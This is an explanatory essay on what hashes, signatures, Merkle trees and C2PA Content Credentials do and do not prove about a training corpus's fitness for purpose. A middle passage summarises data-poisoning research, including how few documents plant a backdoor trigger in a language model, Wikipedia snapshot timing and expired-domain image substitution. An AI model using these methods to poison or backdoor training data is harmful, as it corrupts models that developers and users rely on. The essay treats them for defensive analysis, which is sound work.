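# What provenance and tamper-evidence guarantees say about a training corpus's fitness

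## Training corpora and what makes one fit for a purpose

A training corpus is the collected, filtered and mixed data on which developers train a machine-learning model. For a large language model, it runs to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), most of them from public web pages. For a sound or image classifier, it may be a few thousand recordings or pictures, each labelled with the right answer. Often one organisation collects the data, another cleans them and a third trains on them. People at the end of such a chain want to know the data's provenance, which covers who made or collected them, when and how, and what anyone did to them afterwards. They also want to know the data's integrity, which here means only that nothing has changed since a stated moment. Cryptography offers strong tools for integrity and some help with provenance.

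Data can pass provenance and tamper-evidence checks and still be wrong. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) trained a small neural network to tell vehicles apart by sound, using about 9,600 clips from road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme then changed the labels on 48 truck clips to "car" and trained again. The new model classed 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The exact rate will not carry over to other systems, since the training set held only about 182 trucks and Dahme had relabeled about a quarter of them. If the annotation company had made the same 48 mistakes itself and signed its label file before delivery, every clip would have a known source and the signature would confirm that nobody had changed the file since, but about a quarter of the trucks would still be labeled "car".

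Missing data can go undetected in the same way. *Proof-Gated Publication* (Khan, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which a bug stops a nightly job from reading about 2% of a company's payment records. Every file the job writes passes its checksum, and the finance department sends regulators an incomplete report.

How far can evidence of a corpus's origin and integrity support the judgement that it is fit for a stated purpose, and at what point does somebody have to examine the data?

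### How developers build a corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the whole process for one open language model, built by the Allen Institute for AI. Its web data came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes copies of public web pages. The team took 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024. It added academic PDFs from its own crawler, code from GitHub, mathematical pages and Wikipedia.

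A stored web page contains menus, advertisements and formatting code, so a program has to pick out the main text, and the choice of program matters. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish language model, uses the raw archives because the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies contains leftover menus and boilerplate.

The Olmo team next removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long documents, and pages full of symbols or repetition. It then removed everything a language classifier did not recognise as English. This filtering cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.

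Most of what remained was duplicate material, because crawlers visit the same sites repeatedly. To find exact copies, the team computed a hash of each document's text, a short value that in practice differs whenever the text differs, and kept one document for each value. That alone reduced the pool to 12.8 billion documents. The same method reduced a newer English corpus, *CuraWeb* (2026), from 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion. But two copies of an article with different page footers have different hashes, so the Olmo team also searched for near-copies and then for repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion documents.

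In a corpus like the traffic recordings, people or software then attach an answer, or label, to each example. At web scale, software does nearly all the labelling. The Olmo team used classifiers to give each web document one of 24 topics and a quality score, and used the scores to divide each topic into 20 tiers.

Mixing determines how much of each group the model is trained on. The team trained many small models on different mixtures, measured each on a set of tasks, fitted a statistical model that predicted task results from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. Web text shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the final mix, while program code was repeated to bring it from 137 billion to 409 billion. Full-scale training then began on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens.

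### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The hash used to find duplicates can also detect changes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single bit of the file gives, in practice, an entirely different one. Anyone who recorded the value can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) describes the result as one bit of information, match or no match. A mismatch doesn't distinguish one altered label in a file of 100,000 rows from a broken download.

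A published hash does not protect a file if whoever alters the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer keeps a secret key, which is a large number, and publishes a matching public key. Software hashes the file and combines the result with the secret key to produce the signature. A recipient then checks the signature against the file and the public key, and the check succeeds only if someone with the secret key signed exactly these bits.

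The recipient still doesn't know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party the recipient already trusts, that the key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The third party has checked the applicant's identity but not the applicant's work, and a thief who obtains the secret key can still produce valid signatures.

Developers can use these tools at every stage of corpus building. Dahme lists six places where an attacker could alter unsigned material in the audio project, from the raw recordings and label files to the finished model, and proposes signing each stage's output before the next stage uses it. The same scheme applied to a web corpus looks like this.

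| Stage | What someone can hash or sign | What remains unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling or collecting | The stored pages or recordings | Which sites and people the collection misses |
| Extracting text | The extracted text and the program's version | Whether the main text came through whole |
| Removing duplicates and filtering | The list of surviving documents and the rules | Whether the rules removed the right documents |
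| Labelling | The label file | Whether the labels are right |
| Mixing | The share of each source and the final files | Whether the mixture suits the intended use |
| Training | The finished model | Whether training used the signed files |

With a chain of signatures, a trainer who receives a label file that differs from the one the annotators signed finds out before training starts, and an investigator knows where to look. But whoever runs each stage has to sign its output. Text extraction rewrites every document, so a newspaper's signature on its web page will not verify against the text in the corpus, and the recipient must rely on the party that extracted it.

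*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes paying data owners according to how much their data help a model. It acknowledges that its hashes establish the integrity of the records but do not prove that anyone carried out the training or the valuation correctly.

In practice, much of the provenance chain is missing. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, found that developers commonly bundled data without tracking its original sources, and that source information tended to be lost when they combined hundreds of datasets into one. They judged that no complete system for data provenance existed. They wanted one as a precondition for assessing a corpus's risks, but did not expect it to remove those risks directly.

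### Fitness as a relation between data and use

Long before web-scale training, researchers on business databases had concluded that data quality depends on the user's task. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, took "fitness for use" from the literature on product quality and defined data quality as data "fit for use by data consumers". They then asked 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience what mattered to them as data consumers, which produced 179 attributes. In a second survey, 355 business-school graduates rated the importance of 118 attributes. Statistical analysis reduced these to twenty dimensions, and a sorting exercise with further volunteers left fifteen, in four categories.

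Accuracy received the highest importance rating of any attribute, but it is only one of the fifteen dimensions. Wang and Strong group it with objectivity, believability and reputation under intrinsic quality. Contextual quality covers relevance, timeliness, completeness, the amount of data and the value they add, and nobody can assess these without naming a task. (The remaining categories concern clear presentation and access.) Their example is a US Navy prototype in which a user first specified the task, planning a strike or assessing the damage from one, and then the location, age, resolution and target type of the images needed. A sharp photograph from the day before the strike might help the planner but is useless for assessing damage.

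"Traceability" was one of the five dimensions that Wang and Strong dropped, because their subjects rated it fairly low and could not agree on where it belonged. Yet when managers at an investment firm who thought their data were perfect talked to the people using them, they found that those users needed more information about sources to judge whether the data were believable. Users seem to have wanted provenance as evidence of another quality. Wang and Strong's survey of American business people in the 1990s, with a response rate of 24%, cannot establish how much each dimension should count in a training corpus, but the basic idea that fitness is how well a corpus serves a stated purpose does not depend on the weights.

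The Olmo corpus shows why the definition of fitness has to include a purpose. Its builders kept only English documents, which suits a model that will work in English. *MoganBert-TR* also drew on Common Crawl, but it selected Turkish pages and put them through a Turkish quality filter. If the Turkish project used the Olmo corpus instead, the hash would be the same and every signature would still verify, but the corpus would be almost completely unfit for the project's purpose.

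A corpus's hash depends only on its contents, but its fitness also depends on the purpose it is used for. A matching hash therefore cannot establish whether a corpus is fit for a purpose unless someone has examined the corpus with that purpose in mind. Auditors who have done so can publish the hash with their findings, so that later users can confirm that they have the same corpus.

Improving a corpus for one purpose can also make it worse for another. *Olmo 3* tested its optimised web mixture on small models and found that average results improved, but results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. When it changed the target tasks to favour question answering, mathematics or coding, the optimisation procedure produced different mixtures.

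### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law makes fitness for purpose a legal duty for the data behind some AI systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification and the safety components of some regulated products. Under Article 10(3), the data sets used to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including with regard to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Article 10(4) requires them to take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use.

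The phrase "to the best extent possible" matters because labelled datasets of any size contain some errors. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article omits the phrase and refers to data "free of errors".

Article 10(2) lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover. One is the origin of the data and the process of collection. Others include labelling and cleaning, assumptions about what the data measure, suitability, possible biases, and gaps. A provider could therefore document the origin of every file and still breach paragraph 3. It could also breach paragraph 2 despite holding excellent data, because it lacks records. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between duties to disclose information about a dataset and duties to disclose information about its supply chain.

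As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Duties for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I were to follow on 2 August 2027. Shortly before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, but providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

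### Authenticity, reliability and accuracy

Archivists met a version of this problem when offices moved from paper to electronic records. The archival scholar Luciana Duranti set out the main distinction in her 1995 paper *Reliability and Authenticity*. A record is authentic when it is the document it is presented as, free of later manipulation or substitution. It is reliable when a user can treat it as the fact it stands for, as an official treats a certificate of citizenship as proof that the holder is a citizen. Reliability depends on how complete the record's form is and how strictly rules governed its creation, and Duranti insists that later proof of authenticity adds nothing to it. Sealing or time-stamping an e-mail that somebody wrote under no particular procedure does not make it reliable. Duranti wrote that "authentic, unreliable records are of no use", and she worried that record-keepers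 were putting their effort into seals while growing careless about how records were made.

A third term is accuracy, which Duranti (2007) defines in a later presentation, *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records*, as the correctness and precision of a record's content. In that presentation, authenticity depends on the record's identity and integrity. Reliability depends on the author's competence and the controls on creating the record, while accuracy depends on the author's competence and the controls on recording and transmission. Duranti compares a digital signature to a medieval seal, which showed where a document came from and that it was intact, and kept the sender from disowning it.

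Hashes, signatures and certificates help establish a training corpus's authenticity, which is separate from its reliability and accuracy. A label is reliable if the annotator could tell a truck from a car and worked under rules that would catch mistakes, and it is accurate if it is correct. Duranti holds that a record that is both reliable and authentic can be presumed truthful, so proof of origin is evidence of truthfulness when it leads back to a competent author and a controlled procedure. A hospital's signed laboratory results may meet that condition, but an anonymous forum post will not, however well someone has preserved it.

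The archival terms describe records one at a time, though, so they cover only part of a corpus's fitness. A traffic corpus could contain no motorcycles even if every clip in it were authentic, reliable and accurate.

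## What hashing and signing a dataset establish

### Signing a dataset, step by step

Suppose a supplier wants to sign 1,000 traffic recordings of the kind Dahme used, together with their labels. A single hash of the whole file would not locate a change, so in Dahme's design the supplier begins by hashing each record separately:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier ∥ label ∥ hash of the sound file ∥ hash of the features)

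The symbol ∥ means that the software joins the items end to end before hashing them. The features are the chart of a clip's frequencies over time that the network trains on. Because the label goes into the hash, changing "truck" to "car" changes the leaf.

The supplier then combines the 1,000 leaves in a Merkle tree. Software joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 500 values, then does the same to those values and continues until one remains. If a level has an odd number of values, the software adds a filler. A thousand leaves take ten rounds. The last value, called the root, is 256 bits long and depends on every record. To prove that one recording belongs to the dataset, the supplier provides its record and about ten hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. In a dataset of a billion records, the same proof would take about thirty hashes.

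Next, the supplier signs the root with a secret key and enters it in an append-only log, a record that people can add to and whose readers can detect any change to old entries. Dahme suggests the version-control system git, a blockchain, or Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Before training, the trainer recomputes the root from the files on disk, compares it with the signed root, and stops if they differ.

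Suppose annotators gave 30 of the 1,000 recordings the wrong label before the supplier signed. The trainer's software hashes the same wrong labels, computes the same root and finds the signature valid, as it would if 300 labels were wrong. If somebody then changes one label in the trainer's copy, that record's leaf changes, and so does one value at each of the ten levels above it, up to the root. The roots no longer match, so training does not start. If the supplier has also published the values inside the tree, the trainer can follow the differences down from the root and find the altered record in ten steps.

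Verification would fail in the same way if the trainer had corrected one of the 30 wrong labels. The corrected dataset is slightly better than the signed one, but it is a different dataset, so somebody has to sign it again.

### What a valid signature implies

If the check succeeds, the recipient knows that somebody with a particular secret key signed exactly these data. If the root is also in a trusted log, or a trusted timestamping service has countersigned it, the recipient can conclude that the data existed by the time of that entry or countersignature. Without either, the signature gives no reliable date, because signers can write any date into the files they sign.

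A log entry establishes only the latest date on which the data could have been created. A supplier could sign ten-year-old recordings at the same time as recordings made that morning. The latest date can still be useful, for instance by showing that a corpus is older than a test whose questions might otherwise have leaked into it.

These conclusions rest on several assumptions:

- Nobody can find two different datasets with the same root.
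- Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, and nobody but the signer has that key.
- The certificate names the right person or organisation.
- The log's operator cannot rewrite it unnoticed.
- The trainer's software checks the same data that it then trains on.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) state some of these assumptions in their paper on Sentry, a system for signing datasets and models. They assume that the key infrastructure is secure and that people sign and verify on machines no attacker controls. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover changes an employee makes to labels before signing.

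The assumption about forgery may fail with time. Dahme points out that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break two common signature schemes, ECDSA and Ed25519. An attacker could keep today's signed records and forge false ones once such a machine exists. Dahme therefore signs with ML-DSA, a "post-quantum" standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed to withstand quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. An old log entry offers some protection in either case, because a forger in 2035 can't add an entry to a 2026 log as long as the log is still trustworthy.

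A valid signature doesn't imply that the signer made the data, had a right to them or looked at them, because anyone can download a public dataset, compute its root hash and sign it.

### When a signature is evidence of fitness

A signature can still be evidence that a corpus is fit, depending on what the signer does before signing. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of fitness after seeing the signature = odds before × P(signed | fit) ÷ P(signed | unfit)

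The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the signer signs fit corpora with how often it signs unfit ones. A supplier that signs everything it ships signs 100% of both, so the ratio is 1 and the signature doesn't change the odds.

Another supplier checks whether each corpus is fit for a stated purpose, and signs 90% of the fit ones and 30% of the unfit ones. A fit corpus is therefore three times as likely to be signed as an unfit one. Out of 100 fit and 100 unfit corpora, the supplier signs 90 and 30, so a signature raises the probability that a corpus is fit from 50% to 75%. Only 10 of the 80 unsigned corpora are fit, so a missing signature lowers the probability to 12.5%, provided the supplier has screened the corpus. If only one corpus in ten were fit to begin with, a signature would raise the probability to just 25%.

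All of this information comes from the screening. An unsigned note marked "approved" would be just as informative if nobody could copy it. But the owners of the 80 rejected corpora would have good reason to copy it, and once all 200 corpora carried the note, the ratio would return to 1. The signature shows who did the screening and which bytes the result applies to, so nobody can attach the approval to other data.

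To use this argument, a recipient needs estimates of the 90% and the 30%, and only people who have examined a sample of the supplier's corpora can provide them. The figures are also specific to one purpose. For example, a supplier that screens carefully for spam may sign corpora that are unfit for Turkish at the same rate as those that are fit for it.

While signing is rare and laborious, even a signature without screening may slightly raise the odds that a dataset is good, because suppliers who take the trouble to sign are probably careful about other things too. This becomes less true as signing becomes automatic. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Among those models, a signature can't help anyone tell a good model from a poor one.

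CoSAI also describes how signatures could give producers a reason to screen their data. Producers sign claims about what they release, consumers decide whose claims to accept, and a producer caught making a false claim loses their trust. This works only if bad data would make the claim false and someone would discover that. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this hash), provenance claims (this process made it from these inputs) and claims about other properties, such as a test score. The 30 wrong labels would contradict a signed claim that at most 1% of the dataset's labels are wrong, but not a claim about its hash. A supplier that signs only hashes therefore doesn't risk its reputation if the labels are wrong.

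### Signing in current practice

Most of the available tools are for finished models. CoSAI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing, a format and software library from the Open Source Security Foundation. A model usually consists of several files, so the library lists the hash of each file and the producer signs the list. The consumer first decides whether to trust the signer's identity, then checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Producers can use a long-lived key or a short-lived certificate from the Sigstore service. The short-lived certificate reduces the risk that a thief keeps signing with a stolen key. CoSAI says the same approach can cover datasets once the software is ready. It also says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, because these depend on the training process and the data. It advises producers to add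 testing, validation and documentation.

Speed has been one obstacle to signing datasets. Trainers shuffle their data and mix records from many suppliers, and hashing everything on an ordinary processor takes time. Gan and Ghodsi moved the work to the graphics processors that do the training. They used hashes that can be added up in any order, so shuffling makes no difference, and kept a separate running total for each supplier. With small batches, their system cut the share of data-loading time spent on checking from 41% to 13% for a set of 50,000 small images, and from 76% to 5% for a set of 40,000 short texts. It needed 6.5% more storage for the images and 5% more for the texts. These datasets are tiny compared with a web corpus, but the results suggest that processing time and storage are not good reasons to leave a labelled dataset unsigned.

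Two details of the design limit what a trainer can conclude. First, Gan and Ghodsi compute the hash from a record's raw data, such as an image's pixel values, and store the label beside it. A scheme that hashes only the raw data would not detect a changed label, the kind of change that caused the damage in Dahme's experiment. Second, the totals are complete only after the model has trained on every batch once, so a mismatch appears only then, whereas Dahme's trainer checks the data before training.

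Other tools record what each stage of a pipeline did. In the in-toto framework, everyone who handles the software signs a statement of the step they performed, its inputs and its outputs. Atlas, which Gan and Ghodsi also describe, applies this to machine learning. It runs the recording software in an isolated part of the processor, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot easily falsify the record. These attestations can show that a particular version of a filter ran on particular documents and produced a particular output. If that version had a bug that dropped every page containing the letter "ğ", the attestation would still be correct even though most of the Turkish text would be missing.

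The main software standard for provenance, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), sets increasingly strict requirements for recording how a program was built from its source code. Its documentation lists what the standard does not cover. One item is code quality, so meeting a SLSA level does not show that the programmers followed secure practices. Another is malicious producers. The documentation gives the example of SpySheriff, a malicious program sold as protection against spyware, and it offers no remedy against such a producer when the software is closed-source. A third is dependencies, the outside components that a program uses. A program's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its components, so a well-documented program can contain badly documented parts. The same could happen with a corpus if a developer carefully signed a mixture of hundreds of datasets whose origins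 nobody had recorded.

If experts have reviewed a program's source code, SLSA gives users more confidence that the review still applies to the program they receive. Signing a dataset likewise gives users more confidence that an audit of the dataset still applies to the copy they receive.

### Changes before and after the hash

With web datasets, it also matters when somebody first computes the hash. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines two ways an attacker could get harmful material into widely used datasets. Hashes stop one completely and have no effect on the other.

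Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption for each picture, partly because of copyright and storage costs. Everyone who uses the list has to download the pictures themselves, perhaps years later. By then some of the web domains have expired, and a new owner can put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of hundreds of millions of images. To test whether so small a share could matter, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases the model misclassified the picture they had targeted. They did not alter any public data, and they found no sign that anyone else had carried out such an attack.

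If the maintainer hashes each picture when compiling the list, downloaders can prevent this substitution by hashing what arrives and discarding anything that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish such hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. But hashes protect only the downloaders who check them, and many may not. Two older collections of face pictures had included hashes for years, and of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one used them.

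The check also rejects harmless changes. Websites resize pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although the researchers searched the larger domains in the set and found only one suspicious case, a reseller of domain names that served advertisements. A hash check can make a dataset safer, but the 1.1 million images that passed may not be a fair sample of the original set, since they come from sites that don't alter their pictures.

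"Perceptual" hashes stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, so they would keep more of the images. But an attacker can craft a harmful picture that passes the check.

The other kind of attack happens before anyone computes a hash. Developers who train on Wikipedia generally use the complete copies, or snapshots, that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot may capture an edit made shortly before it, and the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer repairs the live page minutes later. Users who checked the snapshot's hash would find that it matched, which would confirm that they all had the same copy, including the vandalised article.

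Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. The estimate assumes that the attacker picks the best possible timing and that Wikipedia would not block or slow down an account making edits on that scale, which it almost certainly would. Both assumptions raise the figure, but it also allows only one attempt per article, which lowers it. The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those Wikipedias were more exposed than the English one. Carlini and colleagues do not expect rates this high in practice, but they argue that far lower rates have been enough in poisoning experiments.

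The defences against late edits depend on people reviewing the text. Wikipedia could take its snapshot in random order, or hold it back for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues calculate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Even then, editors would miss changes that look correct to a human reader.

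A raw crawl of the web has no earlier trusted version to compare a page with, and no community of editors to repair it. Pages also change so much for ordinary reasons that the size of a change is little help in deciding whether to trust it. A hash of the crawl therefore commits to whatever the crawler collected, trustworthy or not. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many separate sites, which would force an attacker to control more sites, but they leave the details open. They also propose public logs for datasets, similar to those for website certificates. Such a log would let people notice if a compromised maintainer gave different users different versions, and users could point out wrong captions over time.

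### How few documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a few bad pages matter in a very large corpus. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training text ranged from about 6 billion tokens for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers added to each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, and behave normally otherwise.

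The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The same pattern held when an existing model received further training on examples of harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

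The study has important limits. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive the safety training developers normally apply afterwards. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened it. They put the documents straight into the training data, so the results do not show how many would have passed a developer's filters. Pages of random words are probably easier to filter out than most attacks. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

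If documents like these are in a corpus when its developer signs it, verification will pass. Someone inspecting the corpus casually would probably miss them too. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, 250 documents among 260 billion tokens are about one in a million, so a person who read a random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Finding them takes a targeted search, such as a program that looks for text with unusual statistics, or tests of the finished model.

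Provenance is more useful than integrity for defending against data poisoning. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data, and a developer who accepts documents only from known sources makes that harder. Once someone finds a poisoned document, good records show where it came from and what else came from there, and a list of hashes immediately shows which other corpora contain exact copies. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to commit first and defenders can examine the data afterwards, though this advantage depends on defenders doing so.

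### The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners

Government guidance recommends both signing data and examining it, though its vocabulary can obscure the difference. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which advises organisations that use AI. It recommends nearly everything described so far: an append-only, signed record of where data came from, hashes to detect changes in storage and transit, and quantum-resistant signatures on the original data. Under the guidance, whoever revises the data should sign the revision. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the organisation should abandon the run and audit the whole database.

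The agencies define "data integrity" in a footnote taken from a glossary of the US intelligence services. In the wide sense, it is the degree to which people can trust data because of their origin, their history and their conformity with "business rules" about how they relate to other data. In the narrow sense, which applies when data are moved, it is the degree to which they have "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". The footnote belongs to a recommendation whose only tools are checksums and hashes, which provide integrity in the narrow sense. A matching hash therefore does not make data trustworthy in the wide sense, though a reader of the footnote could easily conclude that it does. Even the wide sense does not require the data to be correct. For example, a truck labelled "car" conforms to a rule that every clip must have one of six permitted labels.

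Elsewhere the agencies treat the problems separately, listing several risks that can affect data nobody has tampered with and giving each its own remedies.

| Risk | Main remedies the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Statistical bias | Regular audits of the training data, representative data, training and test sets that do not overlap |
| Inaccurate information | Finding and removing it, with fact-checking, comparison of sources and provenance records |
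| Duplicates | Searches for exact and near copies |
| Missing descriptions of the data | Better documentation, checks for completeness, reference data to fill gaps |
| Drift, when the world moves away from the training data | Monitoring of inputs and results, retraining on current data |

None of the specific remedies for these risks involves signatures. Hashing appears once, as a way to find duplicates. Provenance appears under inaccurate information, where it can help because, as the archivists said, a record from a competent source is more likely to be right.

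Souly and colleagues found that the quantity of clean data hardly mattered in their experiments, which weakens one of the agencies' recommendations. Five months earlier, the agencies had suggested adding clean data so that it "outnumbers" the poisoned examples, provided that these are few. Further training on clean text after the poisoning helped somewhat in the experiments, but that is a different measure from making the corpus bigger.

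The NSA and partner agencies advise organisations to check a dataset as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and then to sign it. They also want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset was free of such material when they published it. Signatures made this way should have a likelihood ratio above 1, meaning that a clean dataset is more likely to be signed than a contaminated one. The agencies concede that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering data at web scale, and they ask curators and model developers for evidence, such as test results, that their own methods work. They advise organisations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data not to use it until there is some infrastructure for trusting it.

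## What Content Credentials say about a single item

Unlike the signatures described so far, which cover a whole dataset from the moment its supplier signs it, Content Credentials cover one media file, and their record can begin when a photographer takes the picture. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Sony. In principle, a developer could use them to find out which device or program made each picture in a corpus and what other software later did to it.

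### How a manifest works

A Content Credential, technically called a manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). Suppose somebody photographs a truck for a traffic dataset with a camera that supports the C2PA standard.

The camera first writes the assertions, which are statements about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds and lets others add their own, but every manifest needs at least a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding", which is a hash of the file. The manifest usually sits inside the picture file, so the camera leaves the manifest out of the hash, and it may leave out other parts of the file too.

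The camera then builds the claim, which lists a hash of each assertion, and signs it. A changed picture no longer matches the hard binding, a changed assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and a changed claim no longer matches the signature. A time-stamping service can countersign the result, as with a signed dataset.

The signing key belongs to the camera or program, so a basic credential identifies only the author's equipment. The core standard does not cover people's identities, though extensions let creators add them. This matters because, on Duranti's account, a record's reliability depends on a competent author.

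A validator, the software that checks a manifest, traces the signer's certificate back to an authority on a trust list. C2PA maintains one such list, and users can add their own authorities.

If the photographer crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the program signs a new manifest and keeps the old one inside it. The original picture becomes an "ingredient" of the new one. Ingredients can also be parts of a composite, or inputs such as the prompt given to an image generator, so the history can branch. The editing program checks the original once, when adding it as an ingredient, and records the result. Later users have to rely on that record, because the new file does not normally contain the uncropped picture and they can't check the old hash without it.

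Anyone can delete a manifest, and C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard offers no protection against complete removal. The standard does offer a way to recover a deleted manifest, called a "soft binding". The creator embeds an invisible watermark in the picture, or computes a fingerprint from its visible content, and stores a copy of the manifest online. Someone who finds the picture without its manifest can use the watermark or fingerprint to look up the copy. A soft binding has to tolerate changes to the file, so it can't show that the file is unchanged, and the specification forbids using it as a hard binding. Attackers can also forge watermarks. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that a detector may then find a valid identifier that belongs to a different picture and return the wrong history.

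### What a validator reports

Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (2026) defines three states for a manifest, each of which includes the one before, and one state for the file itself.

| Result | What the validator has established |
|---|---|
| Well-formed manifest | The manifest follows the standard's rules on format and content |
| Valid manifest | Nobody has changed the manifest since signing, the signature dates from the certificate's period of validity, and no check has found the certificate revoked |
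| Trusted manifest | The signer's certificate leads back to an authority on the validator's trust list |
| Valid asset | The manifest is valid, and the parts of the file that its hash covers are unchanged |

A manifest can reach any of these states even if its assertions are false. C2PA's explainer for the standard says that Content Credentials make no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". C2PA also warns that the history may have gaps. If somebody crops a picture in a program that does not support the standard and then opens it in one that does, the second program's signature implicitly covers a crop that the record doesn't show. C2PA acknowledges that a file's history can't by itself show that what the file depicts is accurate, but adds that a credential can still help people judge content if they know and trust the publisher who signed it. As with a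 signed dataset, the useful information then comes from what they know about the signer.

The word "authentic" is easy to misunderstand. The explainer defines authenticity as a set of facts that anyone can check for tampering, and suggests a badge to show users that a file is "authentic and intact". *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for whether content truthfully represents real events, which is probably closer to how most people would read the badge.

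In an independent security analysis of the standard, Golaszewski and colleagues found that even its narrow guarantees can fail. They changed the location stored in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator did not detect the change and displayed the false location. The phone stores the location in a part of the file that the hash excludes, so that users can remove it for privacy. Under the specification, a signer is responsible for a location only if it appears in a signed assertion. A developer who used such coordinates to measure a corpus's geographic coverage would therefore be relying on unsigned data.

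They also found that an attacker can replace a file's trusted timestamp without detection, which weakens credentials as evidence of a picture's age. Some credentials also expire. A signed image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA's remedy is to add a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires. A developer who keeps a corpus for years would benefit from validating each credential on collection and recording the result. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

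### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III its first product to support Content Credentials. The company aimed the function mainly at media organisations and creators who need their work to be highly trusted. By early September a user, Adam Horshack, had found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

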